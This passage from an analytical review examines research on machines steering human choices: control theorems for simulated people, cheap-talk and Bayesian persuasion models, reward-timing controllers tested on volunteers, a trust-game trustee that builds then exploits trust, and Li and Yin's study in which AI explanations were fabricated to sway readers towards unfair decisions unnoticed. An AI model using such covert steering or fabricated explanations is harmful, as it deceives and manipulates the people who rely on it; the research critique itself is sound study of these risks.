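V started at 0.55 and can't fall below 0, so the expected falls can't add up to more than 0.55 and must shrink towards zero. The state can therefore settle only at a point where even the best signal brings no further expected fall. It can't settle while the person is undecided, because the person's own actions lower V on average. At b2, no action can lower V, since a weight of 0 on b1 stays at 0, but a signal that restores a weight of 0.1 to b1 lowers V from 1 to 0.918, so the controller sends it. At b1, the target, any signal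 that disturbs the state raises V, so the controller sends none, and this is the only point where the state can settle.

If the restored weight is 0.1 and the machine then sends no more signals, the person settles in b1 with probability 0.1. If this attempt fails, the machine can try again when the state is back near b2. The probability that every attempt fails is 0.9 after one attempt, 0.48 after seven and below 0.01 after 44. Repeated attempts therefore succeed eventually, provided that each has the same chance as the last. This is a strong assumption for people, who may stop responding to the signals well before the 44th attempt.

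The argument also needs the actions to reveal something about the state. If a1 had probability 0.8 in both conditions, every action would leave the weight at 0.5 and the person would stay undecided. Amini and colleagues therefore require that, for any two conditions, at least one outcome has a different probability in each. Their result still holds if sensors sometimes misread an outcome, as long as the controller knows the error rates and the readings still make it possible to tell the conditions apart.

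With more than two conditions, the controller may be unable to move weight straight to the target. For example, there might be four conditions in a row, b1 to b4, where a signal moves a little weight equally to each neighbour. If the distances are set to 0, 1, 2 and 3, a signal at b2 or b3 brings no average gain, because a move the wrong way adds as much distance as a move the right way removes. Setting the distances to 0, 3, 5 and 6 solves the problem. b3 is then at distance 5 and its neighbours average 4.5, while b2 is at distance 3 and its neighbours average 2.5. Amini and colleagues show how to calculate such distances whenever signals can move weight from any condition to any other, directly or through intermediate conditions. The penalty for being undecided must be small enough not to cancel the gain.

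### Waiting several steps for progress

In classical results of this kind, V must fall on average at every step. A controller that intervenes only every T steps may not achieve that. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (Qin, Cao and Anderson, 2019) shows that it is enough for V to fall on average over T steps, as long as it does not rise on average at any step.

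One of their examples can be simplified to two numbers that a process shrinks in turn. Let V be the larger number. Shrinking the smaller one leaves V unchanged, so V may not fall at every step, but after two steps both numbers have shrunk and V must be lower. Snow and colleagues extend the result to a random interval T by splitting the process into T interleaved sequences and showing that each converges.

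The work of Qin and colleagues also shows that a guarantee of speed would require each intervention to reduce V by some minimum proportion on average. If every intervention removed at least a tenth of V on average, for example, its expected value would fall to at most about 12 per cent of the starting value after 20 interventions. Snow and colleagues prove no such minimum and leave the rate of convergence to future work, so their theorem puts no limit on how many prompts it could take to steer a patient.

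### Is the target action then certain?

Under the theorem, the psychological state converges to a chosen target condition with probability one, and Snow and colleagues conclude that the person converges to the corresponding action. This follows only if a person in that condition is certain to take that action. In the example above, steering raises the probability of a1 from 0.55 to only 0.8, so a person who has fully reached b1 still takes a2 one time in five.

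An appendix to the full version addresses this by making every action a sharp measurement. When the simulated person takes an action, the matrix keeps only the conditions that belong to that action, each of which gives it probability 1. The target action is then certain, but the model treats "press the dispenser, and it is full" and "press the dispenser, and it is empty" as different conditions. Both lead to the same action with certainty, so the two can never be told apart from the person's actions. This violates the requirement that outcomes distinguish every pair of conditions, which Snow and colleagues include in the shorter version's list but not in the corresponding list in the full one.

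The problem may not invalidate the result. Either condition would be enough for a machine whose only goal is the action, and the problem does not arise if the world has only one possible state. But the proof targets one particular condition, so it would need some changes to cover the sharp case.

The sharp case also makes the simulated person easier to steer than a real one. The proof requires the weights to keep a constant average when the control input is zero, and the appendix achieves this by switching off all movement between conditions at that setting. A simulated person who receives no signal therefore repeats the last action forever, so a machine could steer them by sending signals until the target action happened to occur and then stopping. The oscillating preferences that motivate the model also disappear when the control input is zero.

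### Does the state arrive, or only come close?

Another step in the proof treats a state that gets ever closer to the target as one that eventually reaches it exactly and stays there. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on gets ever closer to 1 but never equals it. The same is true of the two-condition example. Each a1 multiplies the odds on b1 by 8/3 and each a2 multiplies them by 2/7, so no finite number of actions can raise a weight below 1 to exactly 1.

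Snow and colleagues use exact arrival to argue that the controller eventually sends zero every time, and that the states between interventions therefore settle as well. Amini and colleagues instead show that the control input shrinks towards zero as the state approaches the target, and claim convergence only in the limit. A similar argument could probably repair the later proof, since a weak signal sent near the target shouldn't move the state far in T steps. The repair would also have to account for the size of the signals, because the original theorem guarantees success only if the bound on the control is small enough, while Snow and colleagues allow any value from −1 to 1.

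Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee for the machine's operator. The probability that the person takes any other action approaches zero, but there may be no point after which they always take the chosen one.

### The simulations, and what the machine has to know

Snow and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two simulations and show one run of each. In both, the simulated person starts with no preference among the actions, and the value of each action is a random number between 0 and 10. With four actions and φ₁ at 0.8, the person converged to the target action after 60 time points, or six interventions. With two actions and φ₁ at 0.25, the person's preferences oscillated before converging after 30 time points, or three interventions.

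These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because someone who picks at random among four actions will hit a given one within six tries 82 per cent of the time. With two actions and three tries, the figure is 88 per cent. The paper doesn't compare the runs with random signals or no signals, so they don't show how much the controller contributed. Both runs also use a fixed interval of 10 time points, so neither tests the random interval, which is the paper's main mathematical advance.

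No people took part. The simulated person follows the same equations that the controller uses to plan, so the runs show that the mathematics works as intended but don't test whether it describes real people. Snow and colleagues assume that the machine knows the person's behavioural parameters exactly, and leave open what would happen if it had only estimates. Amini and colleagues prove that the controller can start with a wrong estimate of the state and still succeed, as long as the estimate doesn't rule out something that is in fact possible. They give no such guarantee for a wrong model of how the state responds.

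Physicists can measure that response in a photon experiment, but somebody would have to find out what a control input of 0.4 means for a person. In the full version, the input directly sets the strength of the links between conditions and φ₃, a parameter for how much the person distinguishes between possible states of the world. The model doesn't connect these settings to a particular sentence, sound or picture on a watch. Experiments would have to show whether learned models of real people can fill this gap.

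Hand-washing also fits the theorem awkwardly because the machine in the theorem brings about one action at every step, whereas a patient has to turn on the tap, use the soap and take a towel in order. A watch would need a new target action at each stage and some assurance that the patient would take it within about a minute.

Like Xu and Dean's controller, this one works the same way whatever the target. Snow and colleagues suggest choosing as the target the action with the highest expected value, given what the machine's sensor shows, but note that the proof doesn't depend on this choice. In the model, a watch could use the controller equally well to lead the patient to skip the soap.

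### When there are only a few chances

The theorem allows the machine as many attempts as it needs, but salespeople and campaigners usually have only a few. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2018), in *Targeting in Quantum Persuasion Problem*, use the same kind of matrix to study how far a sender can move a receiver's beliefs with one or two "measurements", which are questions or pieces of news that lead the receiver to take a definite view on something. The sender chooses the measurements but must report their results truthfully.

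Under classical probability, an honest sender is limited because the receiver's beliefs after the news must average out to the belief she held before. Economists call this Bayesian plausibility, and it is the same martingale property that keeps the average weight at 0.5 in the example above. Suppose a member of parliament puts the probability that a terrorist threat is only moderate at 0.2, and will vote against a state of emergency if that probability reaches 0.6. The sender can raise it to 0.6 at most one third of the time. One third of 0.6 is already 0.2, so reaching that maximum requires her probability to fall to 0 in all other cases.

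Quantum measurements can break this limit, because a question about one subject can disturb the receiver's view of another. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky give the example of a civil liberties activist who wants the same member to vote against the emergency law. If the activist asks her directly whether the threat is moderate, this succeeds with probability 0.2. Instead, the activist first discusses with her whether the European Union regulates the weight of cucumbers. This makes her think about the quality of public decision-making, a perspective she can't hold in mind together with the threat. When the activist then returns to the threat, she calls it moderate with probability 0.5, whatever she learned about cucumbers.

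They prove three general results about such targeting:

- If the receiver's initial state and the target have nothing in common, in the sense that the trace of their product is zero, no single measurement can move her from one to the other.
- With two measurements, a sender who knows her initial state can reach any target with probability at least 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions in the model.
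- If both the initial state and the target are "pure", meaning that they aren't mixtures of other states, the probability is at least 1/2. It rises towards 1 as the two states become more alike.

In the 1/n result, the first measurement leaves the receiver completely confused, giving equal weight to every possibility. The next measurement resolves that confusion in one of n equally likely directions, one of which is the target. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky conclude that a well-chosen distraction can persuade better than relevant arguments.

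The activist can also aim for a nearer state, in which the member would only just vote No without being certain that the threat is moderate. Two measurements reach it with probability 0.916. With one "blind" measurement, where she knows that someone has looked into the question but doesn't learn the answer, she votes No with certainty. But this result depends on the assumption that she breaks ties in the activist's favour, because the measurement leaves her belief at exactly 0.6, where both votes have the same value for her.

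In an earlier paper, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky showed that an unlimited number of measurements can bring a receiver to any belief with near certainty. They consider this result mainly theoretical, because nobody would put up with so many attempts. The same objection applies to the theorem of Snow and colleagues, except where a person carries the machine all day. The targeting results avoid this objection, but they still require a receiver who follows the quantum rules and, usually, a sender who knows the receiver's initial state. The cucumber story is an invented illustration. Classical models can also explain why a change of subject sways people, so evidence that distraction works wouldn't by itself confirm the quantum account.

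## What changes when the person knows the machine has its own aim?

The controllers described so far work on people who never ask why a machine sent a particular signal. A loan officer who discovers that an algorithm skews its scores to influence him can correct for the skew, and the algorithm can then skew them further. Game theory, the mathematics of how parties choose when they anticipate each other's choices, predicts where these adjustments end.

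### Distortion and decoding

Xu and Dean start with a version in which the algorithm and the officer take turns. The officer, who misread probabilities under the fixed decision rule, now understands them but wants a different outcome, for example because he believes that women should get more loans. If m is an applicant's true chance of repaying, the algorithm aims for the decision y = m. If the officer knew m, he would multiply its odds by a factor δ greater than 1 and decide accordingly.

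Suppose δ is 2 and the applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying, or odds of 1.5.

| Turn | Who adjusts | Score shown | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Officer | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Officer | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 0.16 | 0.60 |

On turn 1 the algorithm has to report the true odds of 1.5, and the officer doubles them to 3. On turn 2 the algorithm halves the odds it reports, so his doubling only brings them back to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. The officer then works out what the algorithm did and multiplies by 4, the algorithm responds by dividing by 4, and so on. Whichever side adjusted last gets its preferred decision.

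Meanwhile the scores become useless in practice. After ten adjustments by the algorithm, the applicant's score is about 0.0015. The officer can still decode it in principle, because every true value has its own score. But a screen with two decimal places would show 0.00 for every applicant whose true chance of repaying is below about 0.84. In the limit, the algorithm reports 0 for everyone who isn't certain to repay.

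### Why only a rough message is credible

Xu and Dean then let both sides choose their rules at the same time and look for an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own rule. A precise score can't be part of an equilibrium if the two sides disagree. The officer would decode the score and make his own ideal decision, and the algorithm would then do better with a different score. Xu and Dean prove that in every equilibrium the range of m divides into intervals, and the algorithm's recommendation reveals only which interval contains m. The officer makes the decision that is best for him on average over that interval.

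The proof adapts a theorem from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their game, a sender who knows m sends a message to a receiver, who makes the decision. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver can't check them.

A standard example shows where the intervals come from. Suppose m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the decision to equal m, the sender wants it to equal m + 0.1, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one they want. The sender says "low" if m is below some boundary t and "high" if it is above. The receiver's best response is the midpoint of the reported interval, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high".

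When m is exactly t, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages. If the sender preferred "high" there, they would also say "high" for values slightly below t, and t would not be the boundary. The sender's ideal decision at the boundary, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 0.25

This gives a boundary of t = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at the boundary would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. In Xu and Dean's setting, the person making the decision is the one who prefers the higher value, so the example is reversed and the boundary is at 0.7.

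A third message wouldn't be credible. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have lengths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Mark Dean (2017) derives a general condition equivalent to this one: p messages are possible only if 2p(p − 1) times the bias is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven messages, and a bias of 0.05 allows at most three. At 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, and it conveys no information.

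Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that an equilibrium without any communication, which economists call "babbling", always exists, even if the two sides want the same thing. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they aren't informative, the receiver is right to ignore them.

Both sides do worse without trust. With two messages, the receiver's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no messages and 0 with full honesty. The sender's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the receiver knew m. The sender would therefore be willing to promise to tell the truth before learning m, but once it learns m it has an incentive to exaggerate, and the receiver knows this.

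The theorem holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. Xu and Dean apply the theorem only to cases away from 0 and 1. Near these ends, the officer and the algorithm almost agree, and it remains open whether finer messages could be credible. Xu and Dean also assume that the officer has no information of his own. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives the receiver a private signal and finds that this can make the sender's messages less informative.

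Laboratory experiments support the main prediction. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, players communicated less information as their interests diverged, and average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts.

Even a rough message is credible only because the sender's preferred decision depends on the facts. Sobel shows that if a sender prefers the same action whatever the facts, cheap talk can't influence the receiver. Suppose a shop sets its automated assistant to sell the more expensive headphones to everybody. A shopper who knows this, and can't check the assistant's claims, learns nothing from its recommendation.

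The shopper can learn more if the shop can prove its claims but can't lie. The shop with the lowest return rate would publish it. Shoppers would then assume that a shop that publishes nothing has a worse rate, so the next-best shop would publish too, and so on. This works only if everyone agrees on what counts as better, as Sobel notes, and if shoppers know that the shops have the figures.

### Steering with an honest rule

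A sender who always wants the same action can still influence a wary receiver by committing, before learning the facts, to a rule for what to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order, and the law obliges him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed it and why.

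The prosecutor's best test returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 30 of each receive this result. A defendant with a "guilty" result is therefore guilty with probability one half, and the judge convicts. The remaining 40 defendants are certainly innocent. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

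The judge reasons correctly. Her beliefs after the investigation average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals her prior belief, as Bayesian plausibility requires. The same requirement rules out a conviction rate above 60%. The example assumes that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but the prosecutor could avoid relying on this by designing the investigation to return "guilty" for slightly fewer innocent defendants.

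Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game with the same preferences and initial beliefs. But commitment doesn't always help. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives an example in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. If they start with the same beliefs, the politician can't benefit from any experiment she designs.

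The prosecutor also has to know the judge's initial belief. If her prior probability of guilt is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same "guilty" result raises it only to 0.44, so she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior and needs a design that still works under unfavourable priors.

### Persuasion over time

Dynamic information design extends this analysis to a sender who decides what to reveal as the world changes. In an invented example, a subscription service can see whether a rival has launched a better plan, but its customers can't. If the rival hasn't yet launched one, it has a 20 per cent chance of doing so each month. Customers cancel once they think the chance that a better plan exists is above 50 per cent.

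If the service says nothing, customers' estimate of the probability that the plan has appeared rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over the first four months, and they all cancel in month 4. If the service tells them as soon as the plan appears, it can expect to lose 20 per cent of its remaining customers every month from the start. It does better by committing to say nothing for three months and then to tell just enough customers about the plan each month that those who hear nothing put the probability at 0.5 and stay. About 18 per cent cancel in month 4 and 20 per cent of the rest in each later month, so the losses are almost the same as with full honesty but start three months later.

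*Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) finds a similar pattern when the world switches at random between two states and the sender can communicate very frequently. The sender's best strategy takes the future into account. Depending on the receiver's current belief, the sender either reveals nothing or sends news that moves the belief to one of two chosen values.

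In such models the receiver's action doesn't change the world. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, add this possibility in what they call a Markov persuasion process. One of their examples is a ride-sharing platform that can't give its freelance drivers orders but knows more than they do about where the riders are. Each step runs as follows:

1. A new driver arrives, with a prior belief about demand.
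2. The platform publicly commits to a rule for making recommendations.
3. The platform observes the actual demand and recommends an action.
4. The driver acts, earns something and leaves the model.
5. The driver's action changes the situation for the next driver, for instance by leaving fewer cars in the city centre.

The rule has to be "persuasive", meaning that following each recommendation is in the driver's own interest, given what the recommendation reveals. The platform finds the best rule by working backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the persuasive rule with the highest total of present and expected future payoffs. Suppose drivers think that demand at the airport is high with probability 0.3, and will go there only if that probability is at least 0.5. By the same arithmetic as in the prosecutor example, the platform can send 60 per cent of them. It may prefer to send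 fewer if the city centre would run short of cars an hour later.

Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm for a platform that doesn't know the drivers' prior and must estimate it from data. It makes only recommendations that would be persuasive under every prior still consistent with the data, so an estimation error is unlikely to make drivers refuse. Within that limit, it favours actions with uncertain consequences to learn about them. Its total shortfall against the best policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so with 100 times as many episodes, the upper limit on the average shortfall is about ten times smaller. The platform must know what drivers earn from each action, which Wu and colleagues consider realistic because platforms often set the pay.

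The model assumes that each person appears once and thinks only about the present. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (2024), which studies a sender who has to learn to persuade from scratch, also assumes that receivers think only about the present. Someone who uses the same adviser for years may think further ahead. Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Gan and colleagues that even approximating the best policy against a far-sighted receiver is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

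### Can deployed software commit?

Commitment in these models means that the sender fixes the rule before seeing the case, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender can't depart from it later. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register clinical trials in advance, or where an organisation has a reputation to protect.

Software easily meets the requirement that the rule be fixed in advance, because its code is written before each case arrives. But users of a commercial system usually can't inspect the rule, and the developer can change it overnight or run different versions for different people. A loan officer who sees which applicants repay can estimate the rule from experience, at least until the next update, but someone who buys headphones every few years has too little experience to do so. Wu and colleagues reply that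 platforms have ethical and legal reasons to keep their recommendations persuasive, and that people will follow only a platform with a good reputation.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses partial commitment, using a central bank as an example. With some probability, the bank publishes the report it promised. Otherwise, a political leader chooses the message, and the firm that reads it can't tell which happened.

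The same idea produces a sharp threshold in the prosecutor example. Suppose the prosecutor can sometimes replace the result of the investigation with "guilty". As long as the result is genuine with probability at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent, he can still obtain convictions in 60 per cent of cases by designing an investigation that wrongly implicates fewer innocent defendants, which offsets the replaced results. Below 4/7, the replaced results alone would implicate more than three in seven of the innocent defendants, so the judge would stop believing "guilty" and convict nobody. A developer with a moderately trustworthy system might therefore have as much influence as one with a perfectly trustworthy system.

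### What awareness protects against

The prosecutor example can also show how much the judge gains from knowing his aim. The table gives the results for 100 defendants.

| | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes every result, prosecutor can invent results | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Judge knows his aim, prosecutor can invent results | 0 | 0 | 70 |
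| Judge knows his aim, prosecutor must follow the announced design | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge sees all the facts | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Awareness raises the number of correct decisions from 30 to 70. More generally, a receiver who reasons correctly does at least as well on average as she would without the sender, because she can always ignore the messages. But awareness doesn't give her the facts that the sender withholds. The prosecutor's investigation changes 60 of the judge's decisions without making her right more often, since she would also be right 70 times if she acquitted everyone. The investigation harms the 30 innocent defendants she now convicts, so awareness can protect the person who makes the decision without protecting the people it affects.

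The theory also makes demanding assumptions about the receiver. As Kamenica (2019) explains in a survey, it assumes that people understand how the sender generates information and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They have to know the sender's aim and how far it differs from their own. Xu and Dean don't address how a judge would detect manipulation, and a wrong suspicion makes the decision worse. If the officer in the first example thinks the algorithm has halved the odds when it has reported them unchanged, he decides 0.86 instead of his ideal 0.75.

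Bayesian updating also requires a list of everything that might be true, with a probability for each possibility. One contributor to *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion about applying the model to persuasive AI, expects such a list to be practically impossible to define in most cases.

Finally, the theory covers only influence through information. A Bayesian shopper would use the order of a list of headphones only as a clue to what the shop wants to sell. If the order itself sways a shopper, these theorems don't show that knowing the shop's aim protects that shopper.

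## Do learned models of people steer them in experiments?

The results so far describe idealised people, whose responses follow equations that the machine knows or can estimate. To steer real people, a machine has to learn a model of them from records of their behaviour, and the model will be wrong in places. Researchers have tested how well machines with such models can steer volunteers through rewards, explanations and advice.

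### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the two-square task of Dezfouli and colleagues, the controller could influence people only by timing its 25 rewards for each square over 100 picks. Its model of people was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 484 people and tested the trained controller on 157 new people.

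The new people picked the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76.4 per cent in simulations against the human model. An equal split of rewards would be expected to produce 50 per cent, so the controller achieved about three quarters of the predicted shift.

An invented example shows how timing alone can shift choices. Suppose a person spends half of the 100 picks settled on the target, choosing it 90 per cent of the time, and the other half undecided, choosing each square equally often. That makes 70 picks of the target and 30 of the other square. If the rewards fall at random, the person finds on average 17.5 on the target and 7.5 on the other square, or one reward for every four picks of either square. If the controller places all the rewards in the settled half, the person finds 22.5 on the target and 2.5 on the other square. Picking the target is then rewarded 32 per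 cent of the time, and picking the other square 8 per cent. The controller has kept to its budget, yet the evidence the person has seen gives them good reason to prefer the target.

Dezfouli and colleagues examined the trained controller's tactics in simulations. The controller starts with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person is choosing the target steadily, it uses up the other square's rewards where the person won't find them, and rewards the target only now and then to save some for later. If the person switches to the other square, it briefly rewards the target more often. One simulated person tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The controller responded by placing a reward on the other square just after each failed try, when the person was unlikely to pick it again.

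The controller learned these tactics by training against the human model, and they work poorly on a different kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a controller on simulated people who follow Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and favours the option with the higher estimate. This controller steered Q-learners to the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but steered the human model there only 58.1 per cent of the time. The controller trained against the human model steered Q-learners to the target only 55.2 per cent of the time.

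The learned model of people didn't have to be large. According to their supplement, Dezfouli and colleagues used a network with ten units for this task, so ten numbers summarise everything it retains about a person's history. They kept it small partly because a controller can push people into situations that the original records don't cover, where a more flexible model might predict badly. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, uses a network with only four units to audit reward schedules for covert steering.

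### Slips and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues found a smaller effect in a test of self-control. People watched 350 shapes appear one at a time, pressing the space bar for a common shape and not pressing it for a rare one. The controller could change when the rare shapes appeared but not how many, and it didn't adjust to people's responses. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the rare shapes at random times. These averages exclude the least careful participants, those who made 32 or more errors.

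The controller placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. It didn't save them all for the end, probably because people can stay alert for a short burst.

In the third task, a person played an investor for ten rounds, and the controller played a trustee. In each round the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the controller to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

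The selfish version began with generous repayments, which led people to invest more, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human investors than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, which used the same human model, also built up trust early but then repaid in proportion to the investment. For example, if a person invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each player with 20. With 155 human investors, it produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random or selfish trustee.

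### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to compare two ways of shaping behaviour. "Choice architecture" relies on psychological rules of thumb, such as the rule that first impressions count, while "choice engineering" uses a quantitative model of choice to find the best reward schedule. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, far too many to test on people, but a computer can use a model to search among them.

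In their simulations, optimising a reward schedule helped when it was based on the right model of the learner and backfired when it was based on the wrong one. A rule-of-thumb schedule, which put all the target's rewards first and all the other side's rewards last, led a Q-learner to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learners raised this to 64 per cent, and an adaptive one to 70 per cent. Schedules optimised for a different model, CATIE, did worse than the rule of thumb, at 53 per cent (fixed) and 52 per cent (adaptive).

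The competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive entries. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom made 100 choices under a single entry and earned one cent per reward. As results came in, the organisers assigned more people to the entries that were doing better.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most successful adaptive entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). RaCaS is based on the idea that people enjoy discovering a pattern and dislike losing it, and it contains no equation that predicts a person's next choice. It first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and shortens the intervals again towards the end. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only after they return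 to the target. RaCaS places rewards on the other side only when it also rewards the target, or at the end of the session.

The two nearly identical versions of RaCaS steered 262 people to the target 69.8 per cent of the time on average, more than any other entry in either track. The designers also entered fixed schedules that relied on first impressions and on hiding rewards. The best of these reached about 64 per cent, according to *Behind RaCaS*, their informal account of the competition.

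The table shows these results alongside those from Dezfouli and colleagues and from the simulations. The tests used different participants, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Controller or schedule | Tested on | Adapts to choices? | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a neural-network human model | 157 people | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | 262 people | Yes | 69.8% |
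| RaCaS designers' best fixed schedule | People | No | About 64% |
| Optimised for Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | Yes | 70% |
| Optimised for Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | No | 64% |
| Target's rewards first, the other side's last | Simulated Q-learners | No | 55% |
| Optimised for CATIE | Simulated Q-learners | No | 53% |

### Did models beat intuition?

The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach, which seems to conflict with the success of RaCaS. *Beyond intuition* (2025), a Hebrew University press release about the work, names the winner as a schedule based on CATIE, a model Plonsky designed with Ido Erev. CATIE combines people's tendencies to average past results in similar situations, follow trends, repeat their last choice and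 sometimes explore.

The most likely explanation is that the organisers' conclusion applies only to the fixed schedules. RaCaS competed in the adaptive track, so a CATIE schedule could be the best fixed entry even though RaCaS produced a larger effect. This is an inference from the competition's design and the two sets of claims.

Even among fixed schedules, the advantage of models may have been small. *Behind RaCaS* reports that its authors' best fixed schedule, which also came from psychological intuition, did not differ significantly from the winning CATIE schedule. The press release says the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone. Both statements could be true if the release compares the winner with the intuitive schedules as a group.

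The competition therefore doesn't show whether a quantitative model steers people better than a psychological idea when both can adapt. An adaptive entry can use each choice to set the next reward, which could make up for a cruder account of how people choose. A fairer test would compare RaCaS with adaptive controllers built on CATIE or a neural network, using participants from the same pool.

It is also uncertain how much of RaCaS's effect comes from the appeal of patterns. RaCaS hides the other side's rewards much as Dezfouli and colleagues' controller does. Its participants found about three quarters of their rewards on the target side, which works out at roughly 0.27 rewards per pick there and 0.21 on the other side. So someone who cared only about rewards would also have leaned towards the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they can't separate the appeal of predictability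 from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

The participants gained nothing from the pattern. On average they collected about 25 rewards, as many as they could expect from choosing by coin toss. Those who split their choices fairly evenly between the two sides averaged 28, while the rest averaged 24.6.

### Explanations fitted to the reader

Altering an explanation costs no money, unlike offering a reward. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether a learned human model could steer people this way. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Each case came with an AI's recommendation and scores showing how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had supposedly contributed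 to it. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, normally calculate such scores from the AI's behaviour.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from between 42 and 80 people per task. They trained a small neural network to predict each decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores, and it got between 65 and 79 per cent of decisions right on data kept out of its training. They then used it to write new explanations:

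1. Choose a target decision for the case.
2. Start with random scores.
3. Adjust the scores, a little at a time, in whatever direction makes the human model more likely to predict the target decision.
4. Keep the total of the scores on the side of the AI's actual recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't contradict it.

The scores in this procedure are based on what the human model predicts will sway the reader. They are presented as an explanation of the AI's recommendation, but their only link to the AI is that they add up to the same answer.

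In the hostile version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. They wanted people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to predict reoffending for black defendants but not white ones. The text tasks had similar targets based on the text's political leaning or the group it attacked. In each task, between 65 and 92 people judged 15 cases each with the altered explanations, while others saw LIME or SHAP scores with the same recommendations.

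Li and Yin measured unfairness by how far people's error rates differed between groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they don't. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, with a weaker result for toxicity (p < 0.1). In the bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives (p < 0.01). Three of the eight combinations of task and measure therefore showed a clear effect, so people were steerable to some degree in every task but not on every measure.

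Li and Yin also used the method to help people make more accurate decisions. They altered the explanations to steer people towards a combination of the AI's recommendation and their own independent judgement, which was generally more accurate than either alone. This significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the toxicity task, people already got more than 80 per cent right with ordinary explanations, which left less room for improvement.

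In both versions, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare altered explanations with real ones. The ratings show that the altered explanations didn't cause general dissatisfaction, which is weaker evidence than if people had been asked to spot a fake and failed.

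### An adviser that chooses when to lie

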